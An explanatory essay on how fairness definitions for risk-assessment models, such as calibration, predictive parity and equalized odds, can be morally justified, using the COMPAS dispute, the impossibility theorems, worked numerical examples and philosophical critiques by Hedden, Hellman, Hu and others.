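# The Moral Justification of Fairness Definitions in Machine Learning

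## What is a fairness definition, and what would justify one?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to use a statistical model in deciding how to treat people. Courts consult such models about whom to release before trial, banks about whom to lend to, and employers about whom to interview. A model can work well on average and still make many more mistakes about one racial group than another. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have therefore proposed formal definitions of fairness, which are conditions that anyone with the right data can check. Most require some statistic to be equal across groups. The philosopher Brian Hedden listed eleven such definitions in 2021, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, and in most real settings no model can satisfy all of them. Choosing among them requires moral reasons as well as mathematical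 ones.

### From features to a decision

The models learn from records of past cases. Each record lists a person's features (age, prior convictions, answers to a questionnaire) and an outcome, such as whether police arrested the person again within two years. Training uses these records to build a rule that turns features into a score, usually an estimate of how likely the outcome is. A new defendant's outcome is not yet known, so the court has only the features and the score. A threshold turns the score into a decision by flagging only people who score at or above it.

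The data alone cannot determine the threshold. Lowering it flags more of the people who would be arrested again, but also more of the people who would not. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) describes a juror who is 75% confident that John punched Bill. In a criminal trial she should acquit, because convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go. In a civil suit she should find John liable with the same level of confidence, because the two mistakes are about equally bad. A court that flags defendants at a score of 0.5 instead of 0.8 is likewise judging, at least implicitly, how bad it is to detain someone needlessly.

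### A running example

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, A and B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex that most people think should not affect these decisions. If the court released everyone, police would rearrest 500 people in A and 200 in B. Those shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The tool flags 375 people in A, of whom 300 would be rearrested, and 150 people in B, of whom 120 would be rearrested.

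| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would have a new arrest (true positives) | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, would not (false positives) | 75 | 30 |
| Not flagged, would have a new arrest (false negatives) | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, would not (true negatives) | 425 | 770 |

Four statistics come straight out of this table.

| Statistic | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | flagged ÷ everyone | 37.5% | 15% |
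| Share of flags that are right | true positives ÷ flagged | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | false negatives ÷ all who would have a new arrest | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all who would not | 15% | 3.75% |

Each of the main group definitions requires one or two of these rows to match. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the same share of each group to be flagged, and the tool fails it. Predictive parity requires flags to be right equally often in each group, and the tool meets it exactly. Equalized odds requires equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. The tool fails on false positives, because a person in A who would not be arrested again is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in B.

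The correct denominator for the false positive rate is everyone who lacks the outcome, flagged or not. As worded, the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness instead divides the mistaken flags by all the flags. In the example, that calculation gives 20% for both groups, so an auditor who used it would report no disparity.

Calibration within groups concerns the scores behind the flags. It requires that, in every group, a share *s* of the people given score *s* have the outcome. For example, 70% of the people scored 0.7 in A must have a new arrest, and the same must hold in B. The table cannot show whether the tool meets this condition, because people with many different scores receive the same flag.

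Some definitions concern individuals rather than group statistics. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose of the decision receive similar treatment. Counterfactual fairness requires that, under a stated causal model, a person's prediction would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different.

All of these figures are based on arrests. Hellman points out that nobody has data on who actually reoffends. If police watch group A more closely, part of the gap between 50% and 20% reflects that policing. She cites *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 Supreme Court case in which Oklahoma used young men's higher arrest rates for drunk driving to defend a higher beer-buying age for men. Justice Brennan was not persuaded, because he thought officers arrested reckless young men but chivalrously escorted reckless young women home.

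### The COMPAS dispute

These measures came to public attention in 2016. COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using 137 questions that do not include race. That May, ProPublica's investigation *Machine Bias* reported that the tool's mistakes differed greatly between black and white defendants.

The method is set out in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court and jail records. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism and treated every score above "low" (5 or more) as a flag. For the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, the results were these:

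| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it was about equally predictive for both groups. It called the different error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently, and dismissed the error figures as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". ProPublica accepted that one would expect more flags in a group with more rearrests, but said that this was an incomplete explanation. A judge wants to know how far to trust a flag, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to flag him anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased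 for the sentencer, but that "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased".

The same answer makes the kind of slip described above when it states that 45% of black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified, against 23% of comparable white defendants. Those percentages are shares of the people who had no new arrest (805 of 1,795 and 349 of 1,488). Based on the published counts, 37% of flagged black defendants and 41% of flagged white defendants were misclassified, a small gap in the opposite direction.

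ProPublica's data also contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had built their two-year dataset without a proper cutoff on screening dates, which inflated the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects the share of flags that are correct, because that share depends on the mix of people who do and do not reoffend. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, each of which is calculated within only one of those groups, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

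So the two sides were looking at different rows of the same table, not really disputing the numbers. Computer scientists soon proved that, because the groups had different base rates, no tool whose flags are sometimes right and sometimes wrong could have made all three rows match. Better data would not have settled which row matters.

### What a justification has to supply

The old principle of treating like cases alike does not settle which fairness definition to use, because it does not specify which cases are alike. If two defendants are alike when neither would have a new arrest, equal treatment means an equal chance of avoiding a flag, and the tool in the running example fails. If they are alike when both have a flag, equal treatment means that the flag is equally likely to be right, and the tool passes. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts the legal philosopher H.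 L. A. Hart's general point that the principle stays constant but needs a further criterion, which varies with the purpose, for when cases are alike. A justification for a fairness definition has to supply that criterion and give a moral reason for it. A difference between groups in some statistic is not by itself such a reason, since almost any statistic will differ.

Technical work often proposes formulas for fairness without first defining the concept. *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness* (2025) criticizes a 2019 conference talk whose speaker promised to be precise about what "unfair" means, then presented possible formulas for college admissions without defining the word. The formulas replaced the concept they were meant to capture.

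Anyone justifying a measure must also specify how strong a link they claim between it and fairness. The strongest claim is that the measure *constitutes* fairness, meaning that being fair to the groups consists in equalizing the statistic. A simple case counts against this claim for equalized odds. Suppose the court replaces its tool with a lottery that gives each person a 30% chance of being flagged. On average, the lottery flags 150 of the 500 people in A who would have a new arrest and 150 of the 500 who would not. In B it flags 60 of 200 and 240 of 800. Both groups have a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 70%, and the same share of each group is flagged. Equalized odds and statistical parity both hold, yet hardly anyone would call this a fair way to decide whom to jail.

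Someone who holds only that a measure is *necessary* for fairness can accept the lottery case. On that view, a tool that fails the measure is unfair, but a tool that passes may still be unfair for some other reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Hedden defends calibration within groups in this way. Refuting him would require an example of a tool that is plainly fair but miscalibrated for some group.

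Hellman makes a weaker claim for her own preferred measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She treats a difference in that ratio only as *evidence* of unfairness. In her view, fairness requires a court to weigh the two kinds of error in the same way for every group, and the ratio does not reveal those weights directly because it also depends on the base rate. A difference is a reason to look for biased data, or for an old injustice that the tool is making worse, but it may have an innocent explanation. Equal ratios do not prove that a tool is fair, either. In the running example, A has 75 false positives and 200 false negatives, and B has 30 and 80, so the ratio is 0.375 in both groups even though the false positive rates differ fourfold. Since evidence can mislead, a few counterexamples do little to undermine a measure used only as evidence, but such a measure cannot settle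 a dispute on its own.

### Two kinds of complaint

The lottery is wrong because it denies everyone subject to it something they are presumably owed, a decision that bears some relation to the facts about them. This wrong does not depend on whether it treats one group worse than the other. In 1974, the philosopher Joel Feinberg called justice comparative when we can work out what a person is due only by looking at what others get or can claim, and non-comparative when the facts about that person are enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, John's fair slice of a pie depends on how many other people have a claim to the pie, unless someone has already promised him all of it.

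The two can conflict. In another example from that entry, several candidates deserve an academic honour about equally, but there are fewer honours than candidates. Honouring only some of them is unjust to the rest by comparison, while honouring nobody avoids that injustice but gives every candidate less than they deserve.

All the group measures are comparative. They compare one group's figure with another's, so they cannot show that a tool is too inaccurate to justify locking anyone up. Critics of COMPAS objected both to its inaccuracy and to its skew against one group, sometimes together. The law professor Danielle Citron told ProPublica that the point of due process is accuracy, and she objected to living with a result that is 40% inaccurate and also skewed against a subordinated group. The inaccuracy would be objectionable even if there were only one group, but there would then be no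 skew. American constitutional law roughly separates the two complaints, with the equal protection clause covering how people fare relative to others and the due process clause covering whether they are treated as they should be.

It is not always obvious whether a complaint is comparative. Hellman imagines a professor whose mostly multiple-choice exam measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's, and supposes that the errors give some men better grades than they deserve. A well-prepared man seems to have a grievance as a man, since his good grade no longer sets him apart from less-prepared men who got lucky. But if readers of the grades do not know anyone's sex, a well-prepared woman's good grade does not set her apart from those men either. Hellman concludes that the grievance belongs to all well-prepared students and amounts to a claim to the best available test, and she doubts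 that anyone has such a claim. Her argument depends heavily on the assumption that readers do not know each student's sex. A judge reading a risk score can usually see the defendant, and may well trust the score less for one group than for another. In that case, low-risk members of the less accurately scored group benefit less from a good score than low-risk members of the other group do, so their complaint is comparative.

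### Predicting and allocating

A model that flags someone makes a prediction, and deciding how to treat that person is a separate step. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (Kuppler et al., 2022) argues that much of the literature conflates the two. It reserves "fairness" for the prediction step and "justice" for the rule that distributes the benefit or burden. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may follow a defensible principle of desert. But if its model systematically underestimates women's chances of repaying, the resulting refusals are unfair even if the allocation rule is just.

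The same prediction can also be used with opposite rules. In another of their examples, a university department predicts how often other researchers will cite each person's work. It could invite the top tenth of applicants to interview, on grounds of desert, or offer career support to the bottom tenth of its staff, on grounds of need. A lottery is a poor way to choose whom to jail, but Kuppler and colleagues consider it the closest approach to equal treatment when a good is scarce and indivisible and nobody has a stronger claim to it than anyone else.

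For the prediction step, they propose a demanding standard called error fairness, which requires that the size and direction of a model's errors be unrelated to any feature of the people it scores, whether that feature is race or left-handedness. They concede that no one can fully verify that a model meets this standard, since some features always go unobserved. An institution that controls access to a good can create a new disadvantaged group by using a model that errs against the group's members, who have no other institution to turn to.

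The separation is useful, but it is less clean than they suggest. They hold that there is little room for moral debate at the prediction step. That is plausible for scores, where accuracy is the obvious aim, but much less plausible for false positive rates, which exist only once someone has chosen a threshold and matter more or less depending on what a flag leads to. If a flag in the running example means jail, the 75 people wrongly flagged in group A have the most serious complaint. If it means a place on a job-training programme, those 75 have gained something they did not need, and the 200 people the tool missed have the most to complain about.

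## Why can the group measures not all be satisfied at once?

The fourfold gap in false positive rates in the running example follows from the base rates, 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Redesigning the tool could not have closed this gap while keeping the false negative rates and the reliability of flags equal across the groups, unless the tool's flags were never wrong.

### One equation for the flags

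Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published the equation that links these figures. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome. The tool catches all of these except the share given by the false negative rate, which makes pN × (1 − false negative rate) true positives. Now let v be the share of flags that are right. For every v right flags there are 1 − v wrong ones, so the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who lack the outcome gives:

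false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × (1 − false negative rate)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 3.75% for group B, as in the original table. The last two factors are the same in both groups. The first factor, the odds of the outcome, is four times as large in A, so A's false positive rate is also four times as large.

The measures can all be equal across groups when v = 1. If no flag is ever wrong, both false positive rates are zero whatever the base rates. Writers often call this exception perfect prediction, which is slightly too strong for flags, since such a tool could still miss 40% of the people it should flag in each group.

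In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova reports base rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If flags had been equally reliable for both groups and false negative rates had been equal, the false positive rate would have had to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the difference in base rates accounts for much of the disparity but not all of it.

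A court can still choose which figures to equalize. Each row below describes a possible tool for the same 1,000 people in each group.

| What the court equalizes | Flags in A | Flags in B | What then differs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right flags (80%), false negative rate (40%) | 300 right, 75 wrong | 120 right, 30 wrong | False positive rate: 15%, 3.75% |
| Share of right flags (80%), false positive rate (5%) | 100 right, 25 wrong | 160 right, 40 wrong | False negative rate: 80%, 20% |
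| False negative rate (40%), false positive rate (15%) | 300 right, 75 wrong | 120 right, 120 wrong | Share of right flags: 80%, 50% |
| Share of right flags (80%), flagged share (15%) | 120 right, 30 wrong | 120 right, 30 wrong | Both error rates: 76% and 6% in A, 40% and 3.75% in B |

In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie identify the largest sets of common fairness definitions that a yes-or-no classifier can satisfy together.

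### The same conflict in the scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to flags, but giving judges the scores without a threshold does not avoid the conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration within groups. The other two, called balance conditions, extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. The average score must be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who lack it.

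The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. By calibration, the scores of 100 people scored 0.7 add up to 70, which is also the number of them with the outcome. The same holds at every other score. Across a whole group, then, the scores add up to the number of people with the outcome, and the average score equals the base rate p. That average is also a mix of x and y, weighted by the shares of people with and without the outcome, so in each group:

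px + (1 − p)y = p

Group A's base rate of 0.5 gives x + y = 1. Group B's base rate of 0.2 gives x + 4y = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3y = 0, so y = 0 and x = 1. Any two different base rates lead to the same solution. Since scores run from 0 to 1, everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and no longer imply this result. A court could then satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score would not help it tell people apart. Even with equal base rates, the most accurate calibrated score may fail the balance conditions, for instance because the court can use the records to distinguish high-risk from low-risk people better in one group. The court would then have to give up some accuracy to meet those conditions.

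The proof applies whether the scores come from a judge or a computer, and whatever the reason the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect estimate of who is a carrier must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, or give one sex higher average scores among non-carriers or among carriers.

### Adding statistical parity

Statistical parity requires no record of outcomes, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as one reason many legal and professional frameworks adopt it. It conflicts with calibration when groups have different base rates, because each group's calibrated scores average to its base rate, so the groups' average scores differ.

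Requiring equal flagged shares also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's flagged share combines the flags on people with the outcome and people without it. Under equalized odds, people with the outcome have the same chance of being flagged in A as in B, and so do people without it. If a larger proportion of A has the outcome, the flagged shares can match only if people with and without the outcome are equally likely to be flagged. The tool then flags people regardless of whether they will have the outcome, like the lottery described earlier.

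Whether predictive parity conflicts with statistical parity depends on how predictive parity is defined. The last row of the table satisfies both. But among the people the court did not flag, 45% in A and 9% in B would have a new arrest, so the two measures conflict if predictive parity must also cover unflagged people. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, trace the conflict to how much of the variation between groups the prediction must carry, which is none under statistical parity and all of it under predictive parity.

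*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024), again with unflagged people included, measures each gap as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another. When equalized odds holds, the statistical parity gap and the predictive parity gap add up to the information that group membership carries about the outcome, so reducing one gap increases the other by the same amount.

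### How close can a tool come?

Few auditors would insist on exact equality, and Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other or people with the outcome score at least 1 − f(ε) on average, where f(ε) is √ε multiplied by the larger of 1 and 3√ε + 3/4. For an error of 1%, f is about 0.11. For 5% it is about 0.32, so the theorem no longer rules out a suitable score for A and B, with their 30-point gap in base rates, but it does not show that one exists.

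Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, varied both error rates and the share of flags that are correct in steps of one percentage point, and counted the combinations that Chouldechova's equation allows. With no tolerance for differences between groups, they found 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal base rates. With a ten-point tolerance, they found 199,314. They advise that a five-point tolerance leaves workable options when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20.

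However, a tolerance set in percentage points can allow a large relative disparity. Suppose the court flags 212 people in A, 175 of them correctly, and 103 people in B, 80 of them correctly. The false negative rates are 65% in A and 60% in B, 82.5% and 77.7% of flags are correct, and the false positive rates are 7.4% and 2.9%. Every gap is within five points, but people in A who would not be arrested again are about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in B.

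Bell and colleagues therefore switched to ratios for their tests on real data, requiring each group's figures to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They used five datasets on exams, loans, diabetes and census outcomes, and paired each outcome with a protected attribute. In 29 of 32 pairs, they could find a number of people to select that met all three requirements without making the flags less reliable. The three failures are the pairs whose base rates differ by the largest factor, 2.4 or more; for groups A and B, the factor is 2.5. One failure is a Ukrainian language exam where the rates were 4% for women and 11% for men, which is a small gap in percentage points. Some of the successes were narrow. For diabetes, where the rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, a solution existed only when selecting between 5% and 10% of patients.

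These selections also relied on knowing everyone's outcome in advance. They show that a nearly fair selection is mathematically possible, but a court has to select from features alone. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that can make a nearly fair selection that way. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes a method that is easier to build, which minimizes a weighted total of errors while keeping the difference in false negative rates between groups within a small tolerance. This avoids the conflict by constraining only one measure, so someone still has to justify choosing that measure.

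### Do the theorems make fairness impossible?

That conclusion needs the premise that every measure is necessary for fairness, which the theorems do not prove. Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Hedden rejects the premise in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that most of the measures are not requirements of fairness. If he is right, a tool can violate those measures without wronging anyone.

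A weaker premise is that each measure represents a real moral claim that other claims can outweigh. The theorems then imply that even a court that makes the best available choice leaves some group with a legitimate complaint, and may owe that group something in return.

Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object to the phrase "impossibility of fairness". They point out that the theorems rule out only a perfect balance of three group statistics, and that calling this an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They worry more that the phrase encourages resignation. If every option is unfair by some measure, people may conclude that all options are equally legitimate, which would both vindicate ProPublica and excuse Northpointe. Green and Hu take the proofs to show that there are "no easy answers", not that there are no right ones. They add that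 group statistics leave out non-comparative complaints, such as the complaint that a tool's purpose is unjust.

Green and Hu are right about the phrase, but renaming the conflict does not resolve it. Someone with good moral reasons for wanting both equally reliable flags and equal error rates still has to give up one of them, and a broader view of justice does not by itself tell them which. They expect public deliberation to provide the answer. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) later argued for moving from "formal" to "substantive" fairness, on the grounds that algorithms can meet the mathematical standards and still worsen oppression.

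Another response is to change the base rates. Green and Hu attribute the racial gap in recidivism to centuries of discrimination, and Sahlgren (2024) argues in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* that societies can make fairness feasible over time by removing the inequalities that influence such decisions. Erman, Furendal and Möller reply in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* that feasibility has an important but limited role. The proposal is plausible where injustice causes the gap, but it does not help with a case like the disease that more women carry, or with a decision that a judge has to make this year.

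### Comparing only matched people

In 2023 the philosopher Fabian Beigang proposed changing the comparison instead. Under his proposal, auditors should apply the measures only to groups that they have matched on everything except the protected attribute, according to *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024).

To see how this removes the conflict, suppose the court knows only the length of each defendant's criminal record, and the tool flags everyone with a long record. The numbers below reproduce the running example exactly.

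| Record | Would have a new arrest | Group A | Group B | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (flagged) | 80% | 375 | 150 | 150 |
| Short | 40% | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| None | 0% | 125 | 650 | 125 |

Matching pairs each person in A with someone in B who has the same kind of record, and drops whoever is left over. Each group now has 475 people, of whom 200 would have a new arrest, so the base rates are equal, which is the special case that the theorems allow. The tool flags 150 people in each group, 120 of them correctly. The false positive rate is 10.9% in both groups, and every other measure is also equal.

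This works only if people with the same record are equally likely to have the outcome regardless of group. If police arrest members of A more readily than members of B with identical records, the base rates differ even among people with the same record, and the measures conflict again.

Matching lets a tool satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, but an unfair tool can still satisfy one and fail the other. Honenberger and colleagues also attribute to the proposal the stronger claim that a truly unfair system would fail both to the same extent, which does not follow. Suppose the court flags everyone in matched group A who has a long record, but only half of those in B, chosen by coin toss. Flags are still right 80% of the time in both groups, so predictive parity holds. But the false positive rate in B falls to 5.5%, half of A's, so equalized odds fails and the court is plainly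 favouring B.

To test this idea, Honenberger and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from the COMPAS data, each made up of a black and a white defendant with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. The gap in false positive rates fell from 22.4 percentage points to 8.4, and the gap in the reliability of flags fell from 5.1 points to 2.6. Some of the remaining difference may reflect the many questionnaire answers that they did not match on. Only 20% of defendants in the matched pairs had more than one prior conviction, compared with 51% in the full data, so the comparison left out many of the people the tool was most likely to flag.

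That omission matters for the original complaint, which came from people who were flagged but would not have been arrested again. In the example, group A has 75 such people, and matching drops 45 of them because group B has too few people with long records to pair with them. Those 45 still face the same consequences. A defender of matching can answer that the court flagged them because of their records and would have flagged anyone in B with the same record. This is a good answer if a long record is a fair reason to detain someone. But if the records are long partly because police watched group A more closely, the answer is poor, because matching on the record then treats the effect of that policing as a legitimate difference. Matching on everything except race also assumes that race can be separated from the things that go with it, which is disputed.

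## Must a risk score mean the same thing for every group?

When a court cannot have both calibrated scores and equal error rates, many writers would keep calibration, partly because a miscalibrated score can mislead the judge who reads it. Suppose that 70% of the people scored 0.7 in group A would have a new arrest, but only 50% of the people with that score in group B. A judge who reads 0.7 as a 70% risk overestimates the risk in B, and may detain some of its members for that reason alone. To avoid this error, the judge would have to know about the discrepancy and check a defendant's group before interpreting the score. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden argues that giving a score "different evidential import for the two groups" seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

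This argument supports a condition slightly weaker than calibration. If, in each group, 50% of the people scored 0.7 were arrested again, the score would be wrong by the same amount for both groups. Hedden accepts that fairness may require only that a score mean the same thing in each group, which some writers call weak calibration, and that whether the score matches the actual rate is a matter of accuracy.

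Predictive parity guarantees even less, because it covers only the flags. In the running example, flags are equally reliable in both groups, but police would rearrest 200 of the 625 unflagged people in A (32%) and 80 of the 850 in B (9.4%), so "not flagged" means a much lower chance of rearrest in B. This can happen even when the underlying scores are calibrated. If the court knows only the length of each record, as in the matching example, scores of 0.4 for a short record and 0 for no record would be calibrated. The label "not flagged" combines these two kinds of people, and far more of the unflagged people in A have short records.

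### Coins in two rooms

Hedden bases his case against the other common measures on a thought experiment. Each person receives a biased coin at random and then goes, also at random, to room A or room B. Every coin has a label stating its exact chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In his example, the coins land in exactly the expected proportions:

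| Room | Coins | Score | Prediction | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.75 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 8 | 0.125 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 0.6 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

Half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems do not apply. Even so, the predictor satisfies calibration and violates all ten of the other measures on Hedden's list:

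| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
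| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The predictor gets 12 of the 40 coins wrong, but no other method can be expected to do as well. It ignores the rooms and uses only the feature that matters. It makes more mistakes in B because the coins there are closer to fair and so harder to predict. Hedden concludes that the predictor is perfectly fair. If so, none of the ten measures it violates is necessary for fairness. Calibration cannot fail here, because the label is the true chance of heads, so it is the only one of the eleven that could still be necessary. The coins do not prove that it is. Hedden argues for that separately, on the basis of evidential import.

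### Are rooms enough like races?

Hedden concedes that nobody has ever been oppressed for being in room B and that the room has no influence on the coin. He replies that even an unrealistic counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. He also offers a version with real behaviour, in which any calibrated predictor of reoffending or loan default is applied to people assigned to the rooms at random, even if they came to have their features partly through injustice. The predictor can again violate the other ten measures, but it still does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

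This refutes the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between any two groups, but few people would make that claim. Hedden's definitions compare "each relevant group", and a critic can answer that race is relevant and a room is not. In both versions, random assignment ensures that the room has no effect on anyone's features, whereas critics of COMPAS hold that race does have an effect. The example therefore doesn't rule out a narrower requirement, that error rates be equal between groups when injustice has held one of them back, though that requirement still needs an argument.

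*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a different objection, which Hertweck developed with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. The label on a coin is information about that coin, whereas most machine learning predicts what one person will do from what other people have done. Hedden's second version already covers such predictions, so the objection works only if judging people by others' conduct gives them a claim that coin owners lack. It plausibly does, since a defendant can complain that other people's arrests count against him. But he could make the same complaint if there were only one group, so it does not show that errors must fall equally on two groups.

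Another worry is that the coin predictions have no consequences for anyone. Hellman accepts that equally accurate predictions give a score the same meaning for each group, but she thinks this bears on what a judge should believe, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Hedden answers that the coin predictor would remain fair even if people won or lost money on its predictions, and that a belief can wrong someone by itself. He alludes to a dinner that the black historian John Hope Franklin hosted at the Cosmos Club in 1995, where a woman took him for staff and handed him her coat check. The example is awkward for a defender of calibration because, if most black men at the club were staff, the statistics supported her guess, and it was still an insult.

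### One score, several groups

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) attacks the evidential argument itself. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and a score can be calibrated for one way of dividing people but not for another. In her example, eight groups of equal size each receive a score of 8 out of 10. The last column gives the share of each group that has the outcome.

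| Race | Age | Sex | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 | Male | 80% |
| Black | 35 | Female | 80% |
| Black | 20 | Male | 100% |
| Black | 20 | Female | 60% |
| White | 35 | Male | 100% |
| White | 35 | Female | 60% |
| White | 20 | Male | 90% |
| White | 20 | Female | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, because the share is 80% among black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It is not calibrated by sex, because the share is 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. Emily is white, 20 and female. Her score of 8 indicates a risk of 80% if the judge thinks of her as white, 67.5% if he thinks of her as a woman, and 70% if he uses all three facts. Philosophers have known the difficulty of choosing between such figures for more than a century, and call it the reference class problem. The judge can rely on calibration by race to interpret Emily's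 score only if race is the right group to use for her and for everyone else. Calibrating for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong can themselves be counted as a group.

Hu adds that the argument would still fail if the reference class problem were solved. A judge who knew the right group for each defendant could look up the risk directly and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

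Hedden could reply that he is concerned only with unfairness to people *in virtue of* their group, which he understands as treatment that group membership causes or explains. Hu answers that a statistic cannot establish that group membership played this role. A model that combines dozens of features does not first classify Emily as a woman and then score her. Even if scores are miscalibrated by sex, someone still has to find out whether her sex explains the error in her own score.

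Hu's argument defeats the claim that calibration determines what an individual's score means. It does not defeat the weaker claim that a judge who knows only the score and the defendant's race has no reason to adjust the score for race. But even this weaker claim can fail when the judge knows more. In Hu's table, 70% of the black women scored 8 have the outcome, compared with 65% of the white women, so a judge who already knows the defendant's sex learns something from her race. Hu allows that calibration might have some other justification, or might help auditors look for other kinds of unfairness. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, regards all fairness metrics as diagnostics at best.

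### When calibration requires different treatment

Lippert-Rasmussen denies that calibration is necessary in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. He argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. His article *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* limits the claim to miscalibration that comes from different base rates.

A job interview shows how base rates can have this effect. Suppose that 80% of good candidates and 20% of poor ones pass the interview, whichever group they belong to. If half the candidates in group A are good, 80% of those who pass are good. If only a fifth in group B are good, half of those who pass are good. A pass therefore means different things in the two groups, though every candidate faced the same questions and standard. To make the results calibrated, the employer would have to rate a candidate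 from B lower than an equally impressive candidate from A, which many people would call discrimination.

Hedden discusses a starker case of this conflict in a footnote. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. The only way to calibrate the scores is to assign them by room. He suggests that this may be a real dilemma, or that calibration and blindness to group membership cannot both be necessary, in which case he is inclined to give up blindness. Giving up blindness is easy to accept for rooms but harder for races. It is also in tension with his reason for wanting calibration, which was to avoid treating people differently because of their group.

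### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed another condition in 2022, which he calls base rate tracking. It requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates:

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

In the running example, the groups' average scores must differ by 0.3. Averages of 0.5 and 0.2 pass, but so do 0.6 and 0.3, which overstate both groups' risk by the same amount. Eva is open to a version that uses ratios instead of differences, which averages of 0.6 and 0.3 would fail.

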